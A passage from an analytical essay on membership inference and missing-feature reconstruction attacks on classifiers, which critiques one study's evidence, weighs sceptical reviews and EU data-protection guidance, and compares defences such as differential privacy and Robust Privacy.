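The target model was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, for images and a plain multilayer network for Epsilon. They trained each model for 500 passes over its data. They don't report the models' accuracy on new records, so it is unclear how badly the models overfitted, but 500 passes could cause a lot of overfitting. They name overfitting as a key reason the method works, and suggest early stopping, dropout and differential privacy as defences.

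They chose the unknown features at random. In the images, an unknown pixel is missing all of its colour values. They also tried three published methods for detecting unusual inputs in place of their own distance score. CADE trains a network to place records of the same class close together, then looks for records that are far from their class. MSAD compares a record with normal ones using the internal features of a network, here the shadow model. NCI checks whether the activations in a classifier's last hidden layer align with those typical of the class.

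The method began to work when the neighbour knew about half of the features, and it generally improved as the known share grew, but it got noticeably worse at 90%. This drop is odd, because a neighbour who knows 90% of a record could ignore some of it and do as well as one who knows 80%. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest discarding some known features. When the neighbour knows every feature, there is nothing to recover, so the method fails and an ordinary membership test is used instead.

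The table shows the AUC of their own distance score when 80% of the features were known.

| Gradient steps and step size | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step, size 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 1 step, size 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 1 step, size 10 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1 step, size 100 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 1 step, size 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
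| 20 steps, size 100 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Differences of about 0.02 are probably noise, since two runs with the same settings on STL-10 gave 0.636 and 0.657. The other detectors did somewhat better on STL-10 and Epsilon. NCI had the highest AUC in these tests, 0.78 on Epsilon with a step size of 1,000.

These values are well above guessing, but a neighbour could not rely on them for a single person. On CIFAR-10, with one step of size 100 and a threshold that wrongly accepts 10% of non-members, the distance score found 30% of the members. At those rates, 75% of the records it picks out are members if half of the candidates are, but only 25% if one candidate in ten is. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, measured the same effect with a membership test on complete images. The share of its "member" answers that were correct fell from 87% to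 21% when they changed the pool from five members per non-member to one member per five non-members.

Which features the neighbour knows also matters. Wang and colleagues ranked the features with SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into a contribution from each feature. The test worked much better when the neighbour knew the most important features than when they knew the least important. Knowing the most important features was also better than knowing a random selection when the known share was small, but worse above a certain share. The researchers' explanation is that the remaining unknown features then hardly affect the loss.

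Finally, they simulated a hospital with a classifier that predicts whether diabetic patients will be readmitted. Being in its training data would therefore reveal that a person has diabetes. The neighbour knew three of the classifier's ten features: race, age and gender. The AUC was 0.63 for the distance score, 0.65 for MSAD, and 0.58 for both CADE and NCI.

The AUC of 0.63 is hard to interpret. The method is deterministic once the models are trained, so all patients with the same race, age, gender and label get the same score. In large random samples of the same patient population, each combination would be about equally common among members and non-members, so no score that depends only on the combination could have an AUC much above 0.5. An AUC of 0.63 is possible if the samples were small, so that many combinations belonged to only one or two people, or if the two groups differed for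 some other reason. Either way, there is little reason to expect the same result from a hospital with tens of thousands of patients.

### A simpler explanation: the size of the gradient

The table's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the search recovers a memory. One step from zero does about as well as twenty, with an average AUC of 0.66 over all four data sets and all four detectors in both cases. A search that descends to the bottom of a loss valley should benefit from more steps. It should also have a best step size, because too large a step would jump past the valley, yet the AUC is about as high at a step size of 1,000 as at 100.

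The formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation, which Wang and colleagues do not consider. It is an inference from their algorithm, not an experimental result. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is

∇L = (1 − p) · s

s = (average slope of the other classes' scores) − (slope of the score for y)

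The average weights each of the other classes by its probability. In the lender's logistic model, s is −2 for income.

The factor 1 − p depends only on the loss. It is 0.001 for a record whose correct label the classifier gives a probability of 0.999, and 0.1 for a record where that probability is 0.9. If s is similar for both, the first step moves the second record a hundred times as far. Training pushes p towards 1 on members. Setting part of a member's record to zero changes the input, but a network that has memorised the record may still be more confident about it than about a non-member's. If so, the member's gap stays near zero, while the non-member's fills with large values and ends up far from the centre of the class. The first version reports this pattern, with much lower deviations for members, and attributes it to memory.

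In this reading, the score approximately compares two gradient sizes. If the step is so large that it dominates the distance from the centre, d is roughly η · ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient for the unknown features. The median and the centre no longer matter, and

δ_shadow / δ ≈ (η · ‖g_shadow‖ / MAD) / (η · ‖g‖ / MAD) = ‖g_shadow‖ / ‖g‖

The step size cancels out. But if the step is tiny, the record stays where it was under both models, and every record scores 1.

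An invented example shows the change from one to the other. Suppose the median distance is 10, the MAD is 2, and Anna's record, with zeros for the missing values, is at a distance of 12. Suppose also that the gradient has length 0.01 in the target model and 0.03 in the shadow model, and that each step is at right angles to the line from the centre, in a direction that gives no information about Anna's income.

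| Step size | Distance moved, target model | Distance moved, shadow model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 3.97 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 3.20 |

With even larger steps, the score settles at 3, the ratio of the two gradient lengths. This score marks Anna as a member even though the filled-in values are meaningless.

The measured AUC follows the same pattern. It is close to 0.5 at small step sizes, rises at step sizes somewhere between 1 and 100, and then levels off. The gradient formula may also explain why extra steps add so little. If the first large step raises the probability p of the correct label to nearly 1, the factor 1 − p is then close to zero, and later steps hardly change the record.

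The other findings also fit this explanation. If the neighbour knows only unimportant features, the network responds in much the same way to the record with zeros in it, whoever it belongs to, so the gradients cannot differ much between members and non-members. If 90% of the features are known, the gradient covers only the few unknown ones, and the known features, which stay fixed, make up most of the distance from the centre, so the score moves back towards 1. Wang and colleagues give a similar account of the drop at 90%, so that drop does not favour either explanation.

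### Earlier evidence on gradient size

Researchers already knew that gradients can reveal membership. According to *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), each round of training pushes the gradient of the loss on a training record towards zero. This is the gradient with respect to the weights, but it contains the same factor 1 − p. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the size of the weight gradient as a baseline for membership tests with white-box access and treats a smaller gradient as a sign of membership.

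Rezaei and Liu tested the gradient with respect to the input, which is the one used to recover missing features. They argued that a large input gradient suggests a non-member, because it means the network would be more confident about some slightly different input. They summarised each gradient in seven numbers, such as its length and its largest entry, and gave the tester a big advantage by revealing the membership of up to 80% of the records. On CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly, the test was right between 50% and 54% of the time on three networks, where guessing would give 50%. On a CIFAR-100 network that was right on 99.98% of its training images and 83% of new ones, the test was right 70% of the time and wrongly classed only 6% of non-members as members. So the signal can be strong when a network fits its training data almost perfectly but does clearly worse on new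 data, though it was weak in most of their other tests.

Their images were complete, while those in the partial-record tests have missing pixels, which may even help. A complete image that the network classifies correctly often gets a probability close to 1 whether or not it was in the training data, which leaves little difference to measure. An image with many missing pixels gets a less extreme probability, so members and non-members might differ more clearly. The first version of the partial-record paper has no experiment that tests this.

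If the signal is mostly the factor 1 − p, the neighbour hardly needs the weights, because the classifier's output already shows p. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for complete records. Under mild assumptions about the distribution of models that training can produce, the best possible membership test depends on the classifier only through its loss, so access to the weights adds nothing. For real networks, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* found that adding the size of the gradient raised the overall AUC but gave no improvement at low false-positive rates, where a neighbour could make confident accusations. The revised abstract's claim that the method works with black-box access is consistent with the signal being mostly 1 − p, but also with a search that recovers memorised information by estimating gradients from queries.

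### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct check is to compare the filled-in values with the true ones. The first version does not make this comparison, although the researchers had the complete records. If the search recovers memorised values, the filled-in pixels should be closer to the real pixels for members than for non-members, and closer than zeros or the average pixels of the class. The reported evidence is that members' completed records lie nearer to the centre of their class. This makes the records plausible but does not show that they are accurate, and they might lie just as near the centre with the gap left unfilled.

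The test without optimisation shows that the signal comes from the target model's gradient, which both explanations predict, so it cannot decide between them. Wang and colleagues filled the gaps with random values, skipped the gradient steps, and found that no detector could tell members from non-members. They take this as proof that the reconstruction is essential. But their distance score uses the target model only to compute the gradient, so without that stage it contains no information from the target model and had to fail. The same is true of CADE, which learns from auxiliary data, and MSAD, which relies on the shadow model.

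Three other experiments would tell more:

- Keep the length of each gradient but replace its direction with a random one. If the AUC stays the same, the direction carries no usable memory.
- Keep the direction but scale every gradient to the same length. If the AUC falls to 0.5, only the length mattered.
- Skip the filling, and compare the loss of the record with zeros in it under the target model and the shadow model. If this does as well, the neighbour can do without the search.

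The direction of the gradient may matter. In the 2015 face recogniser without hidden layers, the gradient was a blend of training photographs, so one large step along it would fill the missing features with memorised training data. This might explain the better results of NCI, which uses a record's activations rather than its distance from the centre. NCI might equally do better because it is more sensitive to records that have moved a long way. On the evidence so far, the method detects membership moderately well, and there is no good reason to believe that it recovers the missing values.

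### Filling the gap without the target model

The neighbour could instead fill the gap by ordinary imputation and run a standard membership test on the result. This should be easy for randomly missing pixels, because a missing pixel usually resembles the pixels around it. Ordinary imputation is the obvious comparison for any method that fills the gap from the target model. The first version does not include this comparison, since its alternatives differ only in how they judge the completed record.

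Tao and Shokri did something close to this with shopping records, each with 600 yes-or-no features. Their classifier sorted shoppers into 100 groups with 86% accuracy on new records. They hid ten features of each record, leaving 1,024 possible completions. As a baseline, they filled each gap with the most common value of that feature and ran an existing membership test. Their own method also draws 19 random completions, choosing each hidden value according to how common it is. It runs the test on all 20 completed records, discards the highest 55% of membership scores and averages the remaining scores. This raised the AUC modestly, by 2.6 points with one membership test and 0.9 points with another.

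Discarding the highest scores is the opposite of searching for the completion that minimises the classifier's loss. Tao and Shokri give three reasons not to rely on the single best completion. The true record is very unlikely to be among the completions drawn, a search tends to get stuck in a local optimum, and membership tests often give high scores to unrealistic records.

Oren, Hersko and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Masking Isn't Enough*, go further towards a realistic setting. They examine feature masking, which means withholding sensitive attributes from outsiders in the hope that incomplete records will protect people from such tests. Their attacker has black-box access and works in two stages:

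1. Learn to fill in the withheld attribute from auxiliary data that share some features with the target's records.
2. Run a membership test on the completed record, using shadow models to learn how the classifier's output differs between members and non-members.

The target model was trained on the General Social Survey, and the auxiliary data came from Adult, the 1994 census extract. This setting is harder than that of Wang and colleagues, who assume auxiliary data from the same distribution as the training data. Outsiders rarely have such data, as Kabir and colleagues argued about imputation. Oren and colleagues also compared several ways of filling in the missing attribute: simple statistics, models that predict it, and two kinds of neural network that learn to generate or complete table rows. Language models could replace the auxiliary table when little data was available.

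Their test judged membership correctly up to 59.3% of the time when a sensitive feature was withheld entirely. If members and non-members were equally numerous, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 59.3% accuracy would correspond to an AUC of at least about 0.59. That AUC is close to the lower end of what Wang and colleagues got with white-box access and 20% of the features missing. The data sets differ, so the two results do not show which method is better. But a simpler method with less access did about as well, which weakens the case for searching through the target model.

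A best result of 59.3% is too weak to support Oren and colleagues' claim that the protection from feature masking is an illusion. It shows that the test still does better than guessing when one feature is withheld. How much protection the masking gave depends on how well the same test does on complete records. If it is right 60% of the time there, masking achieved almost nothing, and if it is right 75% of the time, masking removed more than half of the test's advantage over guessing.

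They also found that the test worked better when the imputation was more accurate, and that the withheld feature's importance to the target model made no difference. Importance mattered a great deal in the SHAP experiments, probably because the gap was filled differently. Starting from zeros when an important feature is missing gives the network an input quite unlike the real record, while a good guess gives it nearly the right input whichever feature is missing. The number of missing features also differs, since the SHAP experiments hid up to 90% of them.

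Zhao and colleagues found that membership tests have difficulty telling training records from near copies, which helps to explain why a good guess at the missing value is enough. This difficulty hinders attribute inference, but it helps a neighbour who only wants to know whether Anna was in the training data, because a wrong income has little effect on the answer. Yeom and colleagues had turned a membership test into a way of guessing attributes, but here a positive answer gives the neighbour no reason to believe the income filled in. That income is a guess from the auxiliary data, and the test does not change how reliable it is.

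## What the inference would disclose about a patient

A membership test can reveal something sensitive even if every value it fills in is wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats most of the residents of a small community. Every training record belongs to a diabetic patient, so a neighbour who learns that Anna's record is among them also learns that she has diabetes, even though the data have no column for diabetes and the neighbour knows only her race, age and gender.

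In the researchers' story, the attacker succeeds. Their measurements are less dramatic, with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.65.

### From a test result to a belief

What the neighbour should conclude from a positive result depends on the test's error rates and on what they believed beforehand. Let p be the neighbour's initial belief that Anna is in the training data. Let TPR be the share of members that the test picks out, and FPR the share of non-members that it picks out by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives

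P(member | positive) = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Put another way, a positive result multiplies the odds that Anna is a member by TPR / FPR.

Wang and colleagues do not report these rates for the hospital. On CIFAR-10 images with 20% of the pixels missing, one run of their method identified 28% of members and wrongly accepted 10% of non-members, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 2.8. These rates normally imply an AUC of at least 0.59, so they slightly overstate the performance of the two hospital detectors that scored 0.58. The table shows how they would change the neighbour's belief.

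| Belief before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 13% | 4% |
| 10% | 24% | 8% |
| 50% | 74% | 44% |

Suppose the town has 10,000 residents and 500 of them are in the training data, so a randomly chosen resident has a 5% chance of being a member. If the neighbour tested everyone, the test would pick out 140 members and 950 non-members. A starting belief of 50% is only reasonable if the neighbour already has other evidence, such as having seen Anna go into the diabetes clinic, in which case the test adds to an already strong suspicion.

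Even these figures are probably too favourable to the neighbour, because a correct "yes" means only that someone with Anna's race, age and gender is in the data. If k residents share those three values and each has an independent chance p of being a member, a perfect test would raise the neighbour's belief about Anna from p to

p / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

If p is 5% and there are 60 such residents, the neighbour's belief rises from 5% to 5.2%. It rises to 35% if there are three, and to 100% if Anna is the only one. A perfect answer to this question would therefore expose the town's only 90-year-old woman of a particular ethnic group, but the neighbour would learn almost nothing from it about a 60-year-old from the majority.

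The neighbour also has to supply a label, which here is whether the hospital readmitted the patient. A neighbour who already knows that Anna was readmitted after diabetes treatment doesn't need the test, and one who doesn't know would have to try both labels. The non-members in Wang and colleagues' test also appear to come from the same collection of diabetic patients as the members, whereas most people in Anna's town have no diabetes. The AUC therefore doesn't directly measure how well the test separates the hospital's diabetic patients from the rest of the town.

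### The sceptical case

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that membership tests seldom reveal anything for certain. Training data rarely cover a whole population, so a record that matches what the neighbour knows about Anna may belong to someone else with the same known features, and Anna can plausibly deny that it is hers. If the data do cover everyone, she can't deny it, but then her membership was never a secret. The neighbour could still learn a hidden attribute, but only if it is the same in every matching record. If two matching records have very different incomes, for instance, the neighbour can't tell which is Anna's.

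Domingo-Ferrer raises a related objection to reconstruction. A membership test uses a threshold to separate members from non-members, but someone who has reconstructed a record has no comparable criterion for deciding whether it is real. They could run a membership test on the record, but the same doubts would apply to that test.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, call the first argument the membership paradox and add a review of 13 influential attacks on neural-network classifiers. Between them, the original papers had tested these attacks on 61 combinations of attack and data set. Jebreel and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic threat:

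- The classifier is not badly overfitted, which they take to mean that its accuracy on new records is at most 10 points below its accuracy on the training data.
- Its accuracy is within 5% of the best published result, since nobody would deploy a much worse one.
- At least 95% of the records that the attack calls members really are members, when one candidate in ten is a member.
- The attack does not need several extra models or other heavy computation.

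The classifier was overfitted in 27 of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge, and its accuracy on new records was uncompetitive in 38 of the 50 that reported it. The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61 combinations, and 8 of the 13 attacks were resource-intensive. No attack met all four conditions.

The reliability condition uses the same formula as the table above. Raising the probability from 10% to 95% means raising the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, so a positive result has to multiply the odds by 171. The test in the hospital example multiplies them by only 2.8, so the sceptics are clearly right about that test.

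Their broader argument fits the hospital less well. The paradox assumes that the neighbour already knows Anna belongs to the population that the data cover. A hospital's records could include every diabetic in town while the neighbour still has no idea who the diabetics are, so membership would be both certain and new information. Domingo-Ferrer concedes that if everyone in the training data has the same disease, finding a member discloses the disease, even without a column for it. The remaining argument is that a matching record may be someone else's, which protects Anna well when the neighbour knows three features and much less when they know thirty.

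The computing condition is also stricter than it looks, because Jebreel and colleagues count any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, whatever the models' size. A neighbour may be unable to train fifty copies of a large image classifier but could train fifty copies of a ten-feature hospital model. One attack on handwritten digits met the other three conditions and failed this one because it needed 50 additional models, although it identified just one member.

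### Why an uncertain disclosure can still do harm

Jebreel and colleagues concede that uncertain inferences can provide leads for further investigation, that some records stay vulnerable even in models that generalise well, and that the newest attacks reach near-perfect precision on the few records they pick out.

A membership inference attack can look harmless on average and still identify a few people almost with certainty. The test from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* identified 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 while wrongly accepting about one non-member in 100,000. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of membership by 2,200, which raises a 5% prior probability to 99%. Among 500 patients in the training data, about 11 would be exposed almost beyond doubt, while the other 489 would hardly be affected. These rates come from complete photographs, so they don't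 carry over to a patient with three known features. Earlier sections also found that some groups and individuals are much easier to guess than others.

Institutions also usually decide without certainty. An insurer that charged more to everyone the weak test picked out would be acting on a 13% chance of diabetes instead of 5%. It might still profit, but 950 of the 1,090 people paying more would not be in the diabetes data.

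The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, sets a lower standard than the sceptics. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), an inference doesn't have to be perfectly accurate or absolutely certain. It has to be close enough, and confident enough, for someone to distinguish a person from others and treat them differently. Success against a single person can be enough, and a data set is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it.

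The draft also limits this rule with an example. If someone uses a company's data to estimate all its employees' salaries and gets one right, but can't tell which one, the EDPB does not count this as a successful inference. The weak hospital test seems closer to this example, because the neighbour can't tell the 140 right answers from the 950 wrong ones. A test that singled out 11 patients with 99% confidence would count as a successful inference.

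The EDPB also expects attacks to improve. It notes that most known techniques already run on ordinary hardware, that AI agents will probably make them cheaper, and that data once considered anonymous can become personal again. It warns against relying on an outsider's apparent lack of motive, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. It lists neighbours among the people who might identify someone, and says they may know a great deal about a person but usually have little access to the data.

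### When a trained model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people and does not apply to anonymous information. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis for sharing the readmission model if the model is personal data, but can publish it freely if it is anonymous.

In December 2024, answering questions from the Irish regulator, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects related to the processing* (2024) said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it, deliberately or not, by querying the model. Regulators must consider all the means that the hospital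 or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Extraction includes probabilistic extraction, and the EDPB treats statistically inferred data as personal even when it is inaccurate.

The opinion lists attacks that a developer might test against, including attribute inference, membership inference and model inversion. It cites the 2015 experiments on survey answers and faces, and *The Secret Revealer*, as examples of what extraction research has achieved. Passing such tests shows resistance only to the attacks tested. A model that anyone can download needs tougher testing than one that only hospital staff can use. A developer who can't document that the protection works may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

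In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's, as summarised in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026). The readmission model might therefore be anonymous for a research group abroad that knows nothing about the town, but personal for an insurer with a list of its residents. However, the research group could not simply pass the model on, because the EDPB says that data also become personal for a holder who is reasonably likely to hand them to someone who may be able to identify people.

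The draft guidelines followed in July 2026, and according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment on them until 30 October. They update a 2014 opinion on which the EDPB had still relied in its opinion on AI models. They contain a legal version of the distinction between information about a person and information about a population. An inference counts against anonymity only if it meets all of these conditions:

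- It concerns one identified or identifiable person.
- Acting on it could affect that person's rights or interests.
- It relies on the data in question, and nobody could have drawn it from general knowledge or from facts about the population at large.

To check the last condition, the EDPB suggests producing two versions of the released data, one from the original records and one without the records of the person concerned. If the inference works equally well on both, it comes from the population. This is the check Francis described, with a model in place of a table. One of the draft's examples resembles the case of Anna's lender. A bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes tend not to repay, and the bank applies this to a new applicant. The applicant was never in the data, so the inference does not make the loan records personal.

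On this test, guessing a stranger's VKORC1 genotype from a warfarin dose would not make the dosing model personal data, and most of the successful guesses on census and hospital records would not make those models personal data either. But a membership test that beats chance does so because the model changes when a person's record is in the training data, so a reliable positive result passes the with-and-without check almost by definition. The EDPB gives the example of a supposedly anonymous data set about a rowing club, from which someone can work out that a man called Alex is a member. Anna's case is the same, with a diabetes clinic in place of the rowing club.

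The guidelines set no percentage for how confident the inference must be. A footnote requires a belief that differs significantly from the prior one, "on which an action could turn". A rise in probability from 5% to 5.2% fails that test and a rise from 5% to 99% passes, but reasonable regulators could disagree about a rise from 50% to 74%. Whatever the model's status, the conclusion "Anna probably has diabetes" is personal data, so an insurer that recorded it would have to comply with the GDPR.

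The definition of personal data may change again. According to the National Law Review, the European Commission has proposed bringing it in line with the Court's ruling as part of the Digital Omnibus package. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed much of the package but expressed significant concerns about the new definition.

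### Matching the protection to the harm

Differential privacy is the most direct protection against membership disclosure, because it limits how far any test can multiply the odds that a record is in the data. At an epsilon of 1, the factor is at most about 2.7, so no test could raise the neighbour's 5% to more than about 12.5%. The weak hospital test already performs at about that level, so the guarantee would do little against it, but it would matter greatly to the 11 patients whom a factor of 2,200 exposes. However, Domingo-Ferrer says that meaningful privacy settings can lower a classifier's accuracy by ten points or more, and Jebreel and colleagues add that in health care even a one-point drop can have serious consequences.

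Jebreel and colleagues prefer to change the data. Their suggestions include training on a random sample of the records, making sure that records that look alike differ in their confidential values, and replacing unusual values with synthetic ones. Sampling protects the hospital's patients less than their argument suggests. If the hospital trains on a random half of its 500 diabetic patients, and the weak test treats the other half like anyone else in town, the test picks out 1,045 residents, of whom 95 have diabetes. A positive result then means a 9% chance of diabetes instead of 13%. Against the stronger test, sampling halves the number of exposed patients, but those still in the sample are about as exposed as before, because every record in it still belongs to a diabetic.

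It would work better to vary the confidential value by training on all the hospital's patients, with and without diabetes. Membership would then reveal only that Anna had once been treated there, which is true of most residents. The neighbour would have to guess her diagnosis as a hidden attribute, as in the census and hospital experiments. However, the hospital would no longer have a model specialised in diabetic patients, and it would have to either include the diagnosis as a column in the new training data or leave it out and lose some accuracy.

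None of these measures protects someone who is using the model now. Suppose Anna's record was never in the training data, but an app runs her details through a health model and recommends insulin. Someone who sees the recommendation on her screen, and knows her age and height, can work out which body weights would have produced it. Jin and colleagues designed Robust Privacy to address this harm. The service adds random noise to the submitted record many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. It can then certify, with a small probability α of being wrong, that every record within a certain distance of Anna's would have received the same answer.

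The guarantee follows in two steps. Suppose an observer sees one answer and has to say which of two nearby records produced it. With probability at least 1 − α the answers are identical and the observer can only toss a coin, and in the remaining cases the observer is right at most every time. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

(1 − α) · 1/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2

which is 50.5% for the α of 0.01 that Jin and colleagues used.

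Jin and colleagues tested this on 100,000 health insurance records with a classifier that identifies high-risk patients. The observer knew everything about a patient except their age, saw that the classifier had called them high-risk, and tried different ages to find the youngest that still gave this answer. The researchers measured the range from that age up to 60. Without protection, its median length was 23.5 years. With moderate noise it grew to 27.7 years, and accuracy fell from 100% to 93%. With the strongest noise it reached 30 years and accuracy fell to 84%, which is a modest gain in uncertainty for the accuracy lost. Taking more noisy copies per query improved both accuracy and privacy, but each answer took more computation.

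Robust Privacy worked better against the inversion of face recognisers. The attacker sees only the predicted name and checks whether small changes to the image alter it, and smoothing stops the name from changing in most cases. Jin and colleagues compared Robust Privacy with randomised response, which sometimes returns a random wrong name, and with the noisy training used for differential privacy. They used another classifier to decide whether each reconstruction succeeded, so the success rates may overstate how recognisable the faces were.

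| Protection | Accuracy | Successful reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Randomised response, about 5% wrong names | 95.4% | 71% |
| Noisy training, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Noisy training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Robust Privacy, moderate noise | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, more noise | 95.0% | 17% |

Jin and colleagues do not offer their method as a replacement for differential privacy, which limits what the model stores about its training records. They tested it only against outsiders who see nothing but the predicted label. Someone with the model's weights, as Wang and colleagues assumed in the hospital, can skip the noisy voting and compute gradients directly. The EDPB likewise notes that output controls can make personal data harder to obtain through queries without making it harder to extract from the model itself. The method's benefit therefore depends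 on the hospital keeping the model on its own servers. Even then, the method does not stop an outsider from sending many queries and training a copy of the classifier on the answers.
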